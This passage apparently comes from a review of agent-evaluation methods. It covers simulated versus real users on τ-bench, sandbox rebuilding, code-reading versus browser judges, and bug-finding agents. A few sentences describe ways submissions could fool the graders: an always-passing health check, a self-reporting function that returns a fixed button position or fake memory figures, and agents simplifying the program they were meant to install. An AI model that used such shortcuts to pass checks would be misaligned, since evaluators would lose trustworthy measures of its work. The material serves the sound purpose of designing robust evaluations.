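These figures measure agreement with Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels, because it both labelled the real messages and classified the simulated ones. Naous and colleagues therefore also used 909 conversations, about mathematics tutoring and writing documents, that people had rated themselves. The correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.38 for the smallest model and from 0.30 to 0.40 for the middle one. For the largest, the rise from 0.34 to 0.38 could be chance. Even the trained simulators'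 ratings match people's only loosely.

More realistic criticism would not necessarily be more correct. A simulator trained on people's messages can learn to miss the faults that people miss and to make the same mistaken complaints. AgencyBench's simulated user, by contrast, has to report every unmet item. Evaluators would therefore need to check whether each complaint is true, for example by running the program, and separately check whether a real user would have made it.

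## Whether simulated users behave like real users

The most direct way to test the third premise, that a simulated user acts as people do, is to replace the simulated user with people. If the agent, the tasks and the scoring stay the same, any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the user. Two research teams did this in 2026 with τ-bench, whose customer-service tasks come with written instructions that either a person or a model can follow.

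### The same agent with people and with models

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The team could not tell whether the newer model was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in its training data.

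They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from none to all five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% of the time with the simulated customer on the same tasks.

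Those averages are close, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated a *calibration error*, which compares the success rates at each level of difficulty:

Calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level *i*, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human attempts at that level. An error of zero means the two rates agree at every level.

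Two of the six levels illustrate this. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time. Weighted equally, these gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points give a calibration error of 25.9 points for the two levels. The average success rates, 34.9% with people and 30% with the simulator, differ by only 4.9 points.

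The calibration error across all six levels was 15.1 points, probably in part because of how the team sorted the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt, so the success rate at the lowest level would probably rise in new runs even with the same simulated customer. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after five failures would be one in seven, or 14%. Under that assumption, rerunning the same simulator would by itself produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points. When the team reran the tasks with a slightly different prompt, 11 of the 18 moved to another level. But the sorting cannot explain the whole error, because a rerun would lower the 60% level only to about 57%, still far above the 39.0% with people.

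In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues handled this problem better. They had 451 Americans play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks and had 31 models do the same, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. They graded each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so the grade depended much less on a few lucky or unlucky runs. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so one group could be compared with another.

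The calibration error between the human groups was 8.1 points, so a simulator was unlikely to do much better. The best of the 16 simulators in the study's main results came close to this, with errors ranging from 9.6 points for GPT-4o to 22.0 for HumanLike-7B, a small model trained to write like a person.

The overall success rates differed more. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think these four models struggled to follow the instructions, because they also behaved less like people than most of the other models did.

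The human figure has its own bias because the team kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the part conscientiously. This filter removed spam, but it may also have removed some of the carelessness that real customers show.

### Customers whom the simulator represents poorly

A simulated customer produces one success rate per task, so it cannot match two groups of people if the agent's success rate differs between them. Seshadri and colleagues compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and also compared participants by age and country.

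| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
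| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's 50% success rate with the simulated customer is almost the same as its rate with speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten percentage points higher than its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on the simulator would overestimate how well its agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English.

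The gap between the dialects remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method, with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (25.2%). The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

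Dialect may not be the cause of the gap. The team recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and relied on participants' own descriptions of how they speak. The comparison cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Either way, a benchmark with a single simulated customer would not have revealed the gap.

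### How the behaviour differs

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks for or gives clarification, and signs of frustration or other reactions to errors. Each feature's score is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's values, divided by the sum of the two. For example, GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) = 0.48, or 48 out of 100. The other two comparisons are the calibration error, subtracted from 100, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

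The table gives scores for people compared with other people, for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of any simulator, and for GPT-4o, which had the lowest calibration error in the main results.

| Comparison | People with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
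| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

Communication style accounts for 42% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, while the agent's success rates account for only 4%. GPT-4o wrote less like a person than most of the other simulators, yet it came closest to reproducing the success rates. The index is therefore a poor guide for an evaluator who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed.

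Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed only those two things, later said they were unsure which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns.

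Simulators also gave more generous ratings than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as the participants about the same conversations. It rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

Simulated users can also be less generous than real ones. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had models repeat the tasks while playing those same people. The models reported lower satisfaction than the people had. They matched the people's decisions about whether to buy anything, but only about 2% of the person-model pairs chose the same product.

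τ-bench's score would not match customers' opinions even if the simulator behaved exactly like a customer. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it had scored as successes. A customer may be satisfied with an order that the agent changed incorrectly, and the benchmark's exact database check may reject an acceptable alternative.

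### Whether early disclosure explains the higher success rates

Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that simulated customers are an "easy mode" for agents, inflating success rates because they volunteer information early, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never become frustrated. But Jain and Sandhu found that sharing information early hardly changed the pass rate in the same family of tests.

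These claims conflict less than they seem to, partly because neither study changed disclosure while holding everything else constant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulators with people, and the two differ in many ways besides disclosure. Jain and Sandhu compared simulated conversations in which disclosure happened to vary. They also judged disclosure by a different standard, counting any that broke the customer's written instructions, even if a real customer might have volunteered the same information.

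Some results in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* itself also count against early disclosure as the main cause. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, yet the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B. The comparison is not a clean test because UserLM-8B also had trouble following instructions, but it does mean that extra information alone is not enough to raise success.

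People's own mistakes may explain more. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People misunderstood things, left out requests or only partly followed the instructions. A simulator that makes fewer such mistakes will raise the agent's success rate even if it discloses nothing early. To separate the effect of early disclosure from that of fewer mistakes, an evaluator could run the same simulator twice on the same tasks, once unchanged and once with a program that withholds each fact until the agent asks for it.

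The experiment may have caused some of the human mistakes. A participant acting out a stranger's water bottle exchange may forget which size to ask for, while a customer with a real water bottle would know. The human success rates in both studies could therefore be lower than they would be with real customers.

### Customers who can walk away

A model playing a customer also lacks a real customer's choice to give up. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied this with 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a model the start of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

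The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points closer to buying than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 points closer for those who did not. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. The simulator mostly portrayed people who were losing interest as still considering the offer, and it rarely produced a false decision to buy.

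Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. This reduced its average bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator now made some eventual buyers too reluctant.

Sales conversations are an extreme case, because the agent is trying to change the customer's willingness to buy. Someone who asks an agent to build a game already wants the game, but may still give up after a third broken version. An evaluation would miss this if its simulated user always wrote another careful bug report.

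### Attempts to make simulated users more lifelike

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Lifelike prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite phrases | 11% | 44% | 28% |
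| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it also became twice as uncertain as people, showed even less emotion than before, and reproduced the agent's success rates less well. This shows that correcting visible differences between simulated and real users can make the simulated outcomes less accurate, though a test with one model and 50 tasks can't rule out that a better prompt would work.

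Smaller changes had mixed effects too. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and increased it by 8.6 for Kenyan participants.

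*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested more elaborate methods against 483 of the human conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. One method, PPol, writes detailed personas designed to make simulators more human. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, PPol did well on both of the study's measures of naturalness. But the agent's success rate differed by 34 points from its rate with people, compared with 21 points when the simulator had no persona. The share of failures that were the customer's fault differed by 67 points from the share with people, compared with 12 without a persona.

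Kantharuban and Mueller's method turns recorded conversations into instructions for the simulator. It reduced the error in the success rate to 12 points with Gemini, made no difference with GPT 5.4 Mini and increased the error with Llama 3.1 8B. They recommend measuring agreement on outcomes directly, because a simulator's resemblance to people does not predict that agreement.

### Why raters could not pick out the simulated programmers

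A test by Wu and colleagues seems to contradict all of this, because four raters could not reliably tell SWE-Together's simulated programmers from real ones. The raters saw pairs of coding sessions, one with the original person and one with the simulator, and had to choose the real person. The test covered 52 tasks with three agents each, for 156 pairs and 312 judgements. The raters chose the simulated session 46% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 40.5% to 51.6%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

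The interval is also consistent with raters being right almost 60% of the time. It is probably too narrow, because it appears to treat all 312 judgements as independent, although they came from four people and each recorded session could appear in several pairs. Wu and colleagues also did not include a deliberately poor simulator, which would have shown whether these raters could spot one.

Still, this simulator should be harder to detect than τ-bench's customers, because it can reuse the wording of the real person's messages. Programmers' messages to an agent also tend to be short and practical, with fewer occasions for the polite phrases that give simulated customers away. Models are easier to detect when they have no real message to copy. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 had to guess the last message that a person had sent in each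 of 998 ordinary chatbot conversations. An automated judge scored the real messages at 4.07 for resemblance to a user and GPT-5's at 2.94, with the largest difference in how they paced information.

More importantly, the raters judged whether a conversation looked real, but a conversation can look real and still affect the agent unrealistically. Kim and colleagues found that in almost all their replays, SWE-Together's simulator let the agent continue where the real person had stepped in. Nothing in the simulator's message looks artificial in such cases, but the agent doesn't get the correction that the real person gave.

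Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, showed that measures of simulator quality can miss such failures. They introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. The measures from SWE-Together detected six of the ten faults, and the behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Even the best measure from the VISTA toolkit almost always rated the simulator that approved broken work higher.

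One fault, ending conversations early, even made the simulator seem more realistic, because the normal simulator talked for longer than people did. The shortened conversations were closer to human ones in length and mix of messages, although the simulated users were leaving before the work was finished. The new measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the measures and the faults, so faults designed by other teams would be a harder test.

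### From customer service to building software

Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. A τ-bench customer has a fixed set of facts and wishes, and the main risk is that the agent is never told some of them. Someone who commissions a game, however, reacts to the result and may want something new. The 14-point difference between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore not an estimate of how much simulated users inflate scores in AgencyBench.

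A simulated user could make an agent look either worse or better than it would with real users. Kim and colleagues point out that real programmers can edit files and run tests themselves, which their simulator cannot do, so an agent might do better with people. But their simulator also reads every command the agent runs, while people may only skim, so the simulator could catch mistakes that people would miss.

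Studies of software development provide more evidence on rankings and on how closely simulated users resemble real ones than on success rates. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a language model compared 171 simulated follow-up messages with what the real developers had asked for. About 60% of the simulated messages contained all the developer's requirements, 30% contained at least one but not all, and 11% contained none. In Kim and colleagues' study, 16 people read messages from simulators built on their own coding sessions. They marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three of the 16 complained that the simulator kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

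For a benchmark that compares agents, it matters more whether simulated users produce the same ranking of agents as real users do. Kim and colleagues compared three rankings of five models with Agent Arena, which ranks models by real users' sessions. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the correlation was 0.80 for their own simulator, 0.60 for SWE-Together's and 0.53 for DeepSWE, a benchmark with no user. Five models form only ten pairs, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 comes from the order of a single pair. This is too little to show that either simulator is better than the other, or better than having no user.

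The models' ranking also depended on which users the simulator imitated. On 26 tasks where the person had opened with a detailed request, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 third. On 32 tasks where the opening request was brief, the two swapped places. Each model tried each task only once, so some of this difference may be chance, but it suggests that a benchmark whose users all write detailed requests could favour some agents over others.

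Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran the study closest to AgencyBench's kind of work. They tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had agents build things such as web applications and games. One simulator's reactions ranked the agents most like real users' reactions did, but a different simulator resembled those users most. An evaluator may therefore have to choose a simulator for its rankings or for its realism.

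None of these studies had people and simulators guide the same agents through the same building tasks and then compared the finished work. The WatchPoint study came closest, but with only two students. Li and colleagues had experts rate their simulated user's explanations, but did not have people take its place in guiding the agent. A person who tried the Gomoku game would probably never measure the start button, but might well complain about the lost moves in a restored game. The agent would then get vaguer instructions about fewer details, but could also fix faults that the simulated user does not mention. Its final work could be worse or better.

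## Checking software by running it: scripts, screenshots and browser agents

The fourth premise is that the sandbox run shows how the deliverable behaves. A run can mislead if the program behaves differently in the sandbox than it would for a user, or if the evaluator's clicks and screenshots miss the broken part.

### From a folder of files to evidence

Suppose the draughts game now includes a small server that stores finished games. An automated check would go through these steps.

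1. The evaluator's software starts a container from a clean *image*, a stored template with an operating system, a browser and the packages the task needs.
2. It copies the agent's files into the container.
3. It starts the server and waits for the page to respond.
4. A script opens the page, taps a piece and then a square, and checks a series of *assertions*, statements that must be true at that point. One might be that the board still has 24 pieces.
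5. The script saves screenshots or a video at fixed moments.
6. The judge receives the results of the assertions and the recordings.
7. The software deletes the container, so the next check starts again from the clean image.

*UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, uses containers that each hold a Linux desktop with a browser. One connection shows the screen and accepts mouse and keyboard input, while another inspects the page's elements directly. A container is ready in under 20 seconds, and a server with 16 GB of memory can run about 15 at once. The benchmark uses containers rather than virtual machines because containers share the core of the host's operating system instead of each running their own, so they start faster and more of them fit on one server.

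Speed matters because the number of checks grows quickly. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend 32 web applications over ten requests each, and runs about five browser tests after every request. The resulting 1,600 or so tests per agent would take about 20 hours on one machine. Running the applications in parallel cuts this to under two hours.

Fixed settings make runs comparable but limit which faults a run can reveal. *ArtifactsBench* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025), a benchmark of web pages, games and graphics made by language models, opens every page in a window of 1,024 by 768 pixels, so it would miss a draughts board that fits that window but runs off the edge of a smaller tablet screen.

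### Why graders rebuild the work

A program can work on the agent's machine because of setup steps that its files do not record. For instance, the agent may have started a database by hand without adding the command to the program's files. The program would then fail for anyone who installed it elsewhere.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) designed its grading around this problem. Its 136 tasks ask an agent to turn application code into a running system of connected services. When the agent submits, the grader collects only the types of file the task names in advance, such as the instructions for building containers. It shuts down everything the agent had running, adds the collected files to a clean copy of the project, builds the system again and runs hidden checks on it, so a service the agent started by hand earns no credit. The grader also discards changes to the application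 itself, so an agent can't make the job easier by simplifying the program it was supposed to install. The task description warns the agent about this.

*AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks from university students, records the state of the file system before and after the agent works and grades only the files the agent created or changed. This suits tasks whose output nobody can list in advance, but it doesn't by itself test whether the work would run on another machine.

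Rebuilding creates a timing problem. If a server needs 40 seconds to load its data and the script connects after five, a working program fails. A program that keeps crashing and restarting, meanwhile, can still answer the first request. FDE-Bench waits until the services report that they are ready, then checks that they stay ready for a set period. Ding and colleagues included applications that warm up slowly, so agents cannot rely on standard settings. Readiness was the most common point of failure, accounting for 110 of 313 unsuccessful attempts. In 29 tasks, the checks had enforced a waiting period that was missing from the specification, and the team later added it there.

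A program's own health check is weak evidence that the program works. Ding and colleagues tried submissions with an empty health check, which always reports success. These submissions passed the readiness stage but failed later, when the grader sent real requests and examined the answers.

The Gomoku rubrics in AgencyBench rely on such self-reports in several places. The script gets the start button's position by calling a function that the agent wrote, so a function that always returned (96, 96) would satisfy that item wherever the button was. In the fifth task, a function that estimates memory use must return five whole numbers that never decrease and stay below 64 million, so returning 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would pass. Measuring the button's position in the browser would fix the first problem, and the browser's own memory readings could help with the second.

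Before releasing an FDE-Bench task, Ding and colleagues also check its tests by running a correct solution, which must pass, and three inadequate ones, which must fail. One submits the project unchanged, another copies the specification into configuration files without reading the program, and a third installs a bare program that only answers requests. For 132 of the 136 tasks, a second correct solution also passed, which guards against tests that accept only one way of doing the job.

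### Four ways to examine the same page

A *functional check* tests whether a program does the right thing, and a *visual check* tests whether it looks right. Evaluators can do these checks by reading the code, running a script, showing screenshots to a vision model, or letting an agent use the page. Each method has trouble detecting different faults.

| Hard case | Reading the code | Scripted test | Vision model on screenshots | Agent that uses the page |
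|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "New game" button looks right but does nothing | May notice that no code responds to the button, but can miss a subtler error | Catches it if the script presses the button | Sees a normal button, unless it has pictures from before and after a press | Catches it if it presses the button and notices that nothing changed |
| A captured piece should fade but vanishes at once | Can find the animation code but not confirm that it plays | Can measure the timing, if someone wrote that test | Misses it if the fade would fall between two frames | Misses it if it looks only after each action |
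| A valid page uses unexpected names for its elements | Usually copes, but may insist on the literal wording | Fails the page if it searches for a fixed name | Can recognise a button by its appearance | Can find the button as a person would |
| The server starts late | Rarely sees the delay | Fails the page unless it waits | Sees an error page | Sees an error page unless it waits and reloads |

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of two language models that read only a web page's code with those of a third model, UI-TARS-1.5, that operated the page in a browser. Each of the 502 small tests paired a page with an operation and its expected result, and people had labelled whether the page supported the operation. The last column below is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

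| Method | Accuracy | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reading the code | 75.1% | 90% | About 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 reading the code | 73.7% | 94% | About 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 using the page | 75.1% | 70% | About 19% |

The two methods are almost equally accurate, but they make opposite errors. The code readers found the relevant lines and assumed that they worked. The browser agent sometimes failed to complete an operation and reported its own mistake as a fault in the page. In a pipeline with feedback, code reading would let broken features through undetected, while the browser agent would cause the coding agent to repair features that already worked.

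Combining the code reader and the browser agent helped only a little. For items that involve interaction, Li, Zheng and colleagues accepted a feature if either method accepted it. When they used this rule to choose the better of two pages, agreement with experts rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1. The rule can accept working features that the code reader rejected, but it can't reject a broken one that the code reader accepted, because the browser agent can't overrule an acceptance.

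Scripts are exact and repeatable, but they test only what somebody thought to check. The Gomoku script that plays one horizontal win covers one of the board's 572 possible lines of five. Testing every line would be excessive, but three more short games would cover the vertical and both diagonal directions.

Scripts also need to find the page elements they test. Web-Bench, which WatchPoint used for its tests, tells the agent which names to use. One request specifies the class "list-item", so the script can look for that class. This is fair to the agent, but few customers write requests that way. EvoWeb's requests describe only what the user wants, such as a button that pins a favourite link to the top of its group. An agent in the browser then has to find the button, whatever name the page uses for it.

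Even a flexible judge can be too literal. In one WebDevJudge example, the page needed a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration" but labeled it "Presentation" instead. The judges had instructions to accept equivalent features, but only the human did so. The language model and the browser agent both rejected the page.

The main problem with screenshots is that they miss what happens between them. ArtifactsBench takes three, before, during and after a scripted interaction, and gives them to the judge together with the code. These can show that a menu opened, but not that an animation ran smoothly. The Gomoku replay must show stones appearing one at a time, more than 300 milliseconds apart. At 320 milliseconds per move, a nine-move game lasts about three seconds, so a judge that saw one frame per second would see several stones appear at once and could not tell a correct replay from one that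 skipped moves. A script that recorded the time of each change could distinguish the two.

Li, Zheng and colleagues found that models comparing two web pages gained little from seeing screenshots as well as code. GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on 70.3% of pairs when given both, 69.6% with only the code and 60.6% with only the screenshots. But the screenshots showed each page as it first loaded, so we can't infer much from this result about recordings of a page in use.

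A browser agent's limits can restrict what a benchmark tests. Research engineers working on EvoWeb watched about 200 test runs, then banned tests that involve dragging, sliders, hovering or keyboard navigation because the browser agent could not handle them reliably. The ban makes the remaining results more trustworthy, but EvoWeb can't show whether agents build features that rely on these actions well. The same rule would prevent an evaluator from testing a draughts game in which players drag the pieces, although many people would expect to play that way.

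### When good code outweighs a broken page

In AgencyBench, Li and colleagues average the text and vision judges' scores, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose the code for a Gomoku page looks complete, but an error stops the board from responding to clicks. The text judge gives the page 9. The vision judge gives it 3, and its instructions reserve scores of 3 to 5 for pages that fail to demonstrate key interactions or depart far from the design. The average is still 6.0, which is a pass.

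The rule allows even stranger combinations, because a page passes whenever the two scores add up to 12.

| Text judge's score | Lowest vision score that still passes | What the vision score means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | The recordings are missing, irrelevant or show a broken system |
| 9 | 3 | The page loads, but key interactions are missing or the design is far off |
| 8 | 4 | As above |
| 7 | 5 | As above |
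| 6 | 6 | The main elements work |

Since a pass ends the loop, the simulated user would never mention the unresponsive board.

Averaging makes sense when two judges measure the same thing with random errors, like two thermometers in one room. Here the judges look at different evidence, and perfect code does not make up for a page that nobody can use. An evaluator could instead require at least 6 from each judge, which would fail the page that scored 9 and 3.

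The stricter rule also rejects more good pages. If each judge wrongly fails 10% of good pages, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to pass would reject 19% of them. A vision score of 3 can also be unfair, since it may mean only that the script never triggered a working feature. When the judges' scores differ by several points, the evaluator learns more by opening the page than by applying any formula.

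FDE-Bench avoids such trade-offs by making later checks depend on earlier ones:

Score = 0.25 × (b + b × r + b × r × e + b × r × c)

Each letter is 1 if the system passes a check and 0 if it fails. The checks are whether the system builds (b), becomes ready (r), behaves correctly (e) and meets the remaining requirements (c), such as running the right number of copies. A system that builds but never becomes ready scores 0.25, even if its configuration files are well written. A system that passes every check except behaviour scores 0.75, but the task counts as solved only at 1. A similar rule for games could give no credit for code quality until a script had made one legal move.

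### How closely automated checks match people

In WebDevJudge's main experiment, models compared 654 pairs of web pages. Experts with software backgrounds had already labeled which page in each pair was better or whether they were equal. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for human judges. A system in which UI-TARS-1.5 tested each page against a rubric agreed 60.6% of the time. The system's plans were sometimes too vague to distinguish the pages or so specific that harmless differences counted as failures, and it also made errors when using the pages. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well use a browser better.

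ArtifactsBench reports much higher agreement. In a study of 280 cases with pages from six models, its judge and human experts agreed on up to 90.95% of pairwise comparisons. Its ranking of models was also 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, which is based on people's votes between two pages. These figures are hard to compare with WebDevJudge's because agreement is higher when one page is plainly better and lower when ties count. WebDevJudge's own annotators, working without a rubric, agreed on 65.0% of pairs with ties counted and 91.3% without. A good match between rankings is also weak evidence that the judge detected a dead button on a particular page.

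Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, tested individual verdicts. Their system, AppEvalPilot, reads a project's requirements, writes 15 to 20 test cases, runs them with mouse and keyboard, and marks each as passed, failed or uncertain. They tried it on 49 projects generated by Lovable, a commercial app-building system. Three testing specialists ran the same test cases by hand and separately checked each project against its list of required features. AppEvalPilot's verdicts on the test cases were 92% accurate, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as "up to 87%". Its feature scores correlated with the specialists' scores at 0.85.

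AppEvalPilot seems to pass too many test cases. On average, it passed 74% of them, while the specialists passed 65%. If both averages count every test case equally, almost all of its mistakes were passes that it should not have given. The 92% also covers only cases that AppEvalPilot wrote itself, so a feature it did not test could not lower that figure. Since all 49 projects came from one system, the result may not hold for pages with other kinds of fault.

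The same team also scored projects by reading the code and by looking at screenshots, and both methods gave scores much further from the specialists' scores. The choice of method can reverse a ranking. On 54 tasks, the app builder Bolt led Lovable by 0.69 to 0.58 when scored by code reading, but Lovable led by 0.74 to 0.54 when AppEvalPilot used the finished applications.

EvoWeb provides the most detailed check of a browser judge. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries out each test and returns a verdict of yes, partial or no. Nukrai and colleagues randomly sampled 300 test runs, 100 from each of three types of test. Research engineers then judged each run from the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, without seeing its verdict. When that evidence was not enough, they opened the application themselves.

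Overall, the engineers and the browser judge gave exactly the same verdict 87.7% of the time. They agreed on 95.0% of the 261 runs that the engineers could judge from the screenshots, but on only 38.5% of the 39 that needed live inspection, which produced 24 of the 37 disagreements. The engineers had picked out those 39 because the evidence was unclear, so 38.5% is not an estimate for live testing in general. The 95.0% could include shared mistakes, because the engineers saw only what the browser agent had recorded. If its screenshots left out a fault, the engineers and the judge would both have missed it.

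The agreement also depends on whether the feature worked.

| Engineers' verdict | Runs | Judge: no | Judge: partial | Judge: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 62 | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Partial | 26 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Yes | 212 | 4 | 4 | 204 |

The judge confirmed 96% of the working features but only 77% of the failures, and it gave full marks to 11% of the features that the engineers had failed. Because most features worked, a judge that passed every feature would have agreed with the engineers 71% of the time.

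The judge was also more lenient than the engineers on *integration tests*, which check whether a new feature works together with an older one. The engineers gave these an average score of 0.720, compared with 0.775 for tests of the new feature alone, while the judge gave both 0.770. One of EvoWeb's main findings is that agents do worse on integration. The judge's leniency would make that gap look smaller, so this error does not undermine the finding.

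Changing the judge affected the agents' scores more than their ranking. Nukrai and colleagues had three models from other developers judge all the runs again. The average score of eight agents fell from 0.579 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to as low as 0.457 with another judge. Yet each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents, all among three agents with nearly equal scores. An evaluator could therefore trust the order of agents whose scores are well apart, but should be wary of statements such as "this agent completes 60% of the work".

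### Faults that testing agents reach and still miss

All these judges were told what to look for. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faults an agent finds when it explores an application without that help. The agents saw only screenshots and could take up to 300 actions.

To get realistic bugs in known locations, Wang and colleagues derived 26 patterns from 3,595 real bug fixes and had a language model plant similar bugs in 20 web applications. They then replayed the same clicks on a clean and a faulty copy, and kept a bug only if its symptom appeared in the faulty one. People checked 103 bugs by hand, and 95 passed.

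The best tester was Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

| Stage | Bugs remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted in the applications | 95 |
| Affected part of the page appeared on screen | 90 |
| Agent did what was needed to expose the bug | 79 |
| Agent noticed and reported the bug | 69 |

The agent missed 26 bugs (27.4%). In five cases it never reached the right place, in 11 it reached the place but didn't trigger the bug, and in ten it triggered the bug but didn't notice anything wrong. More exploring would have helped little, since raising the limit to 500 actions added only 3.2 percentage points.

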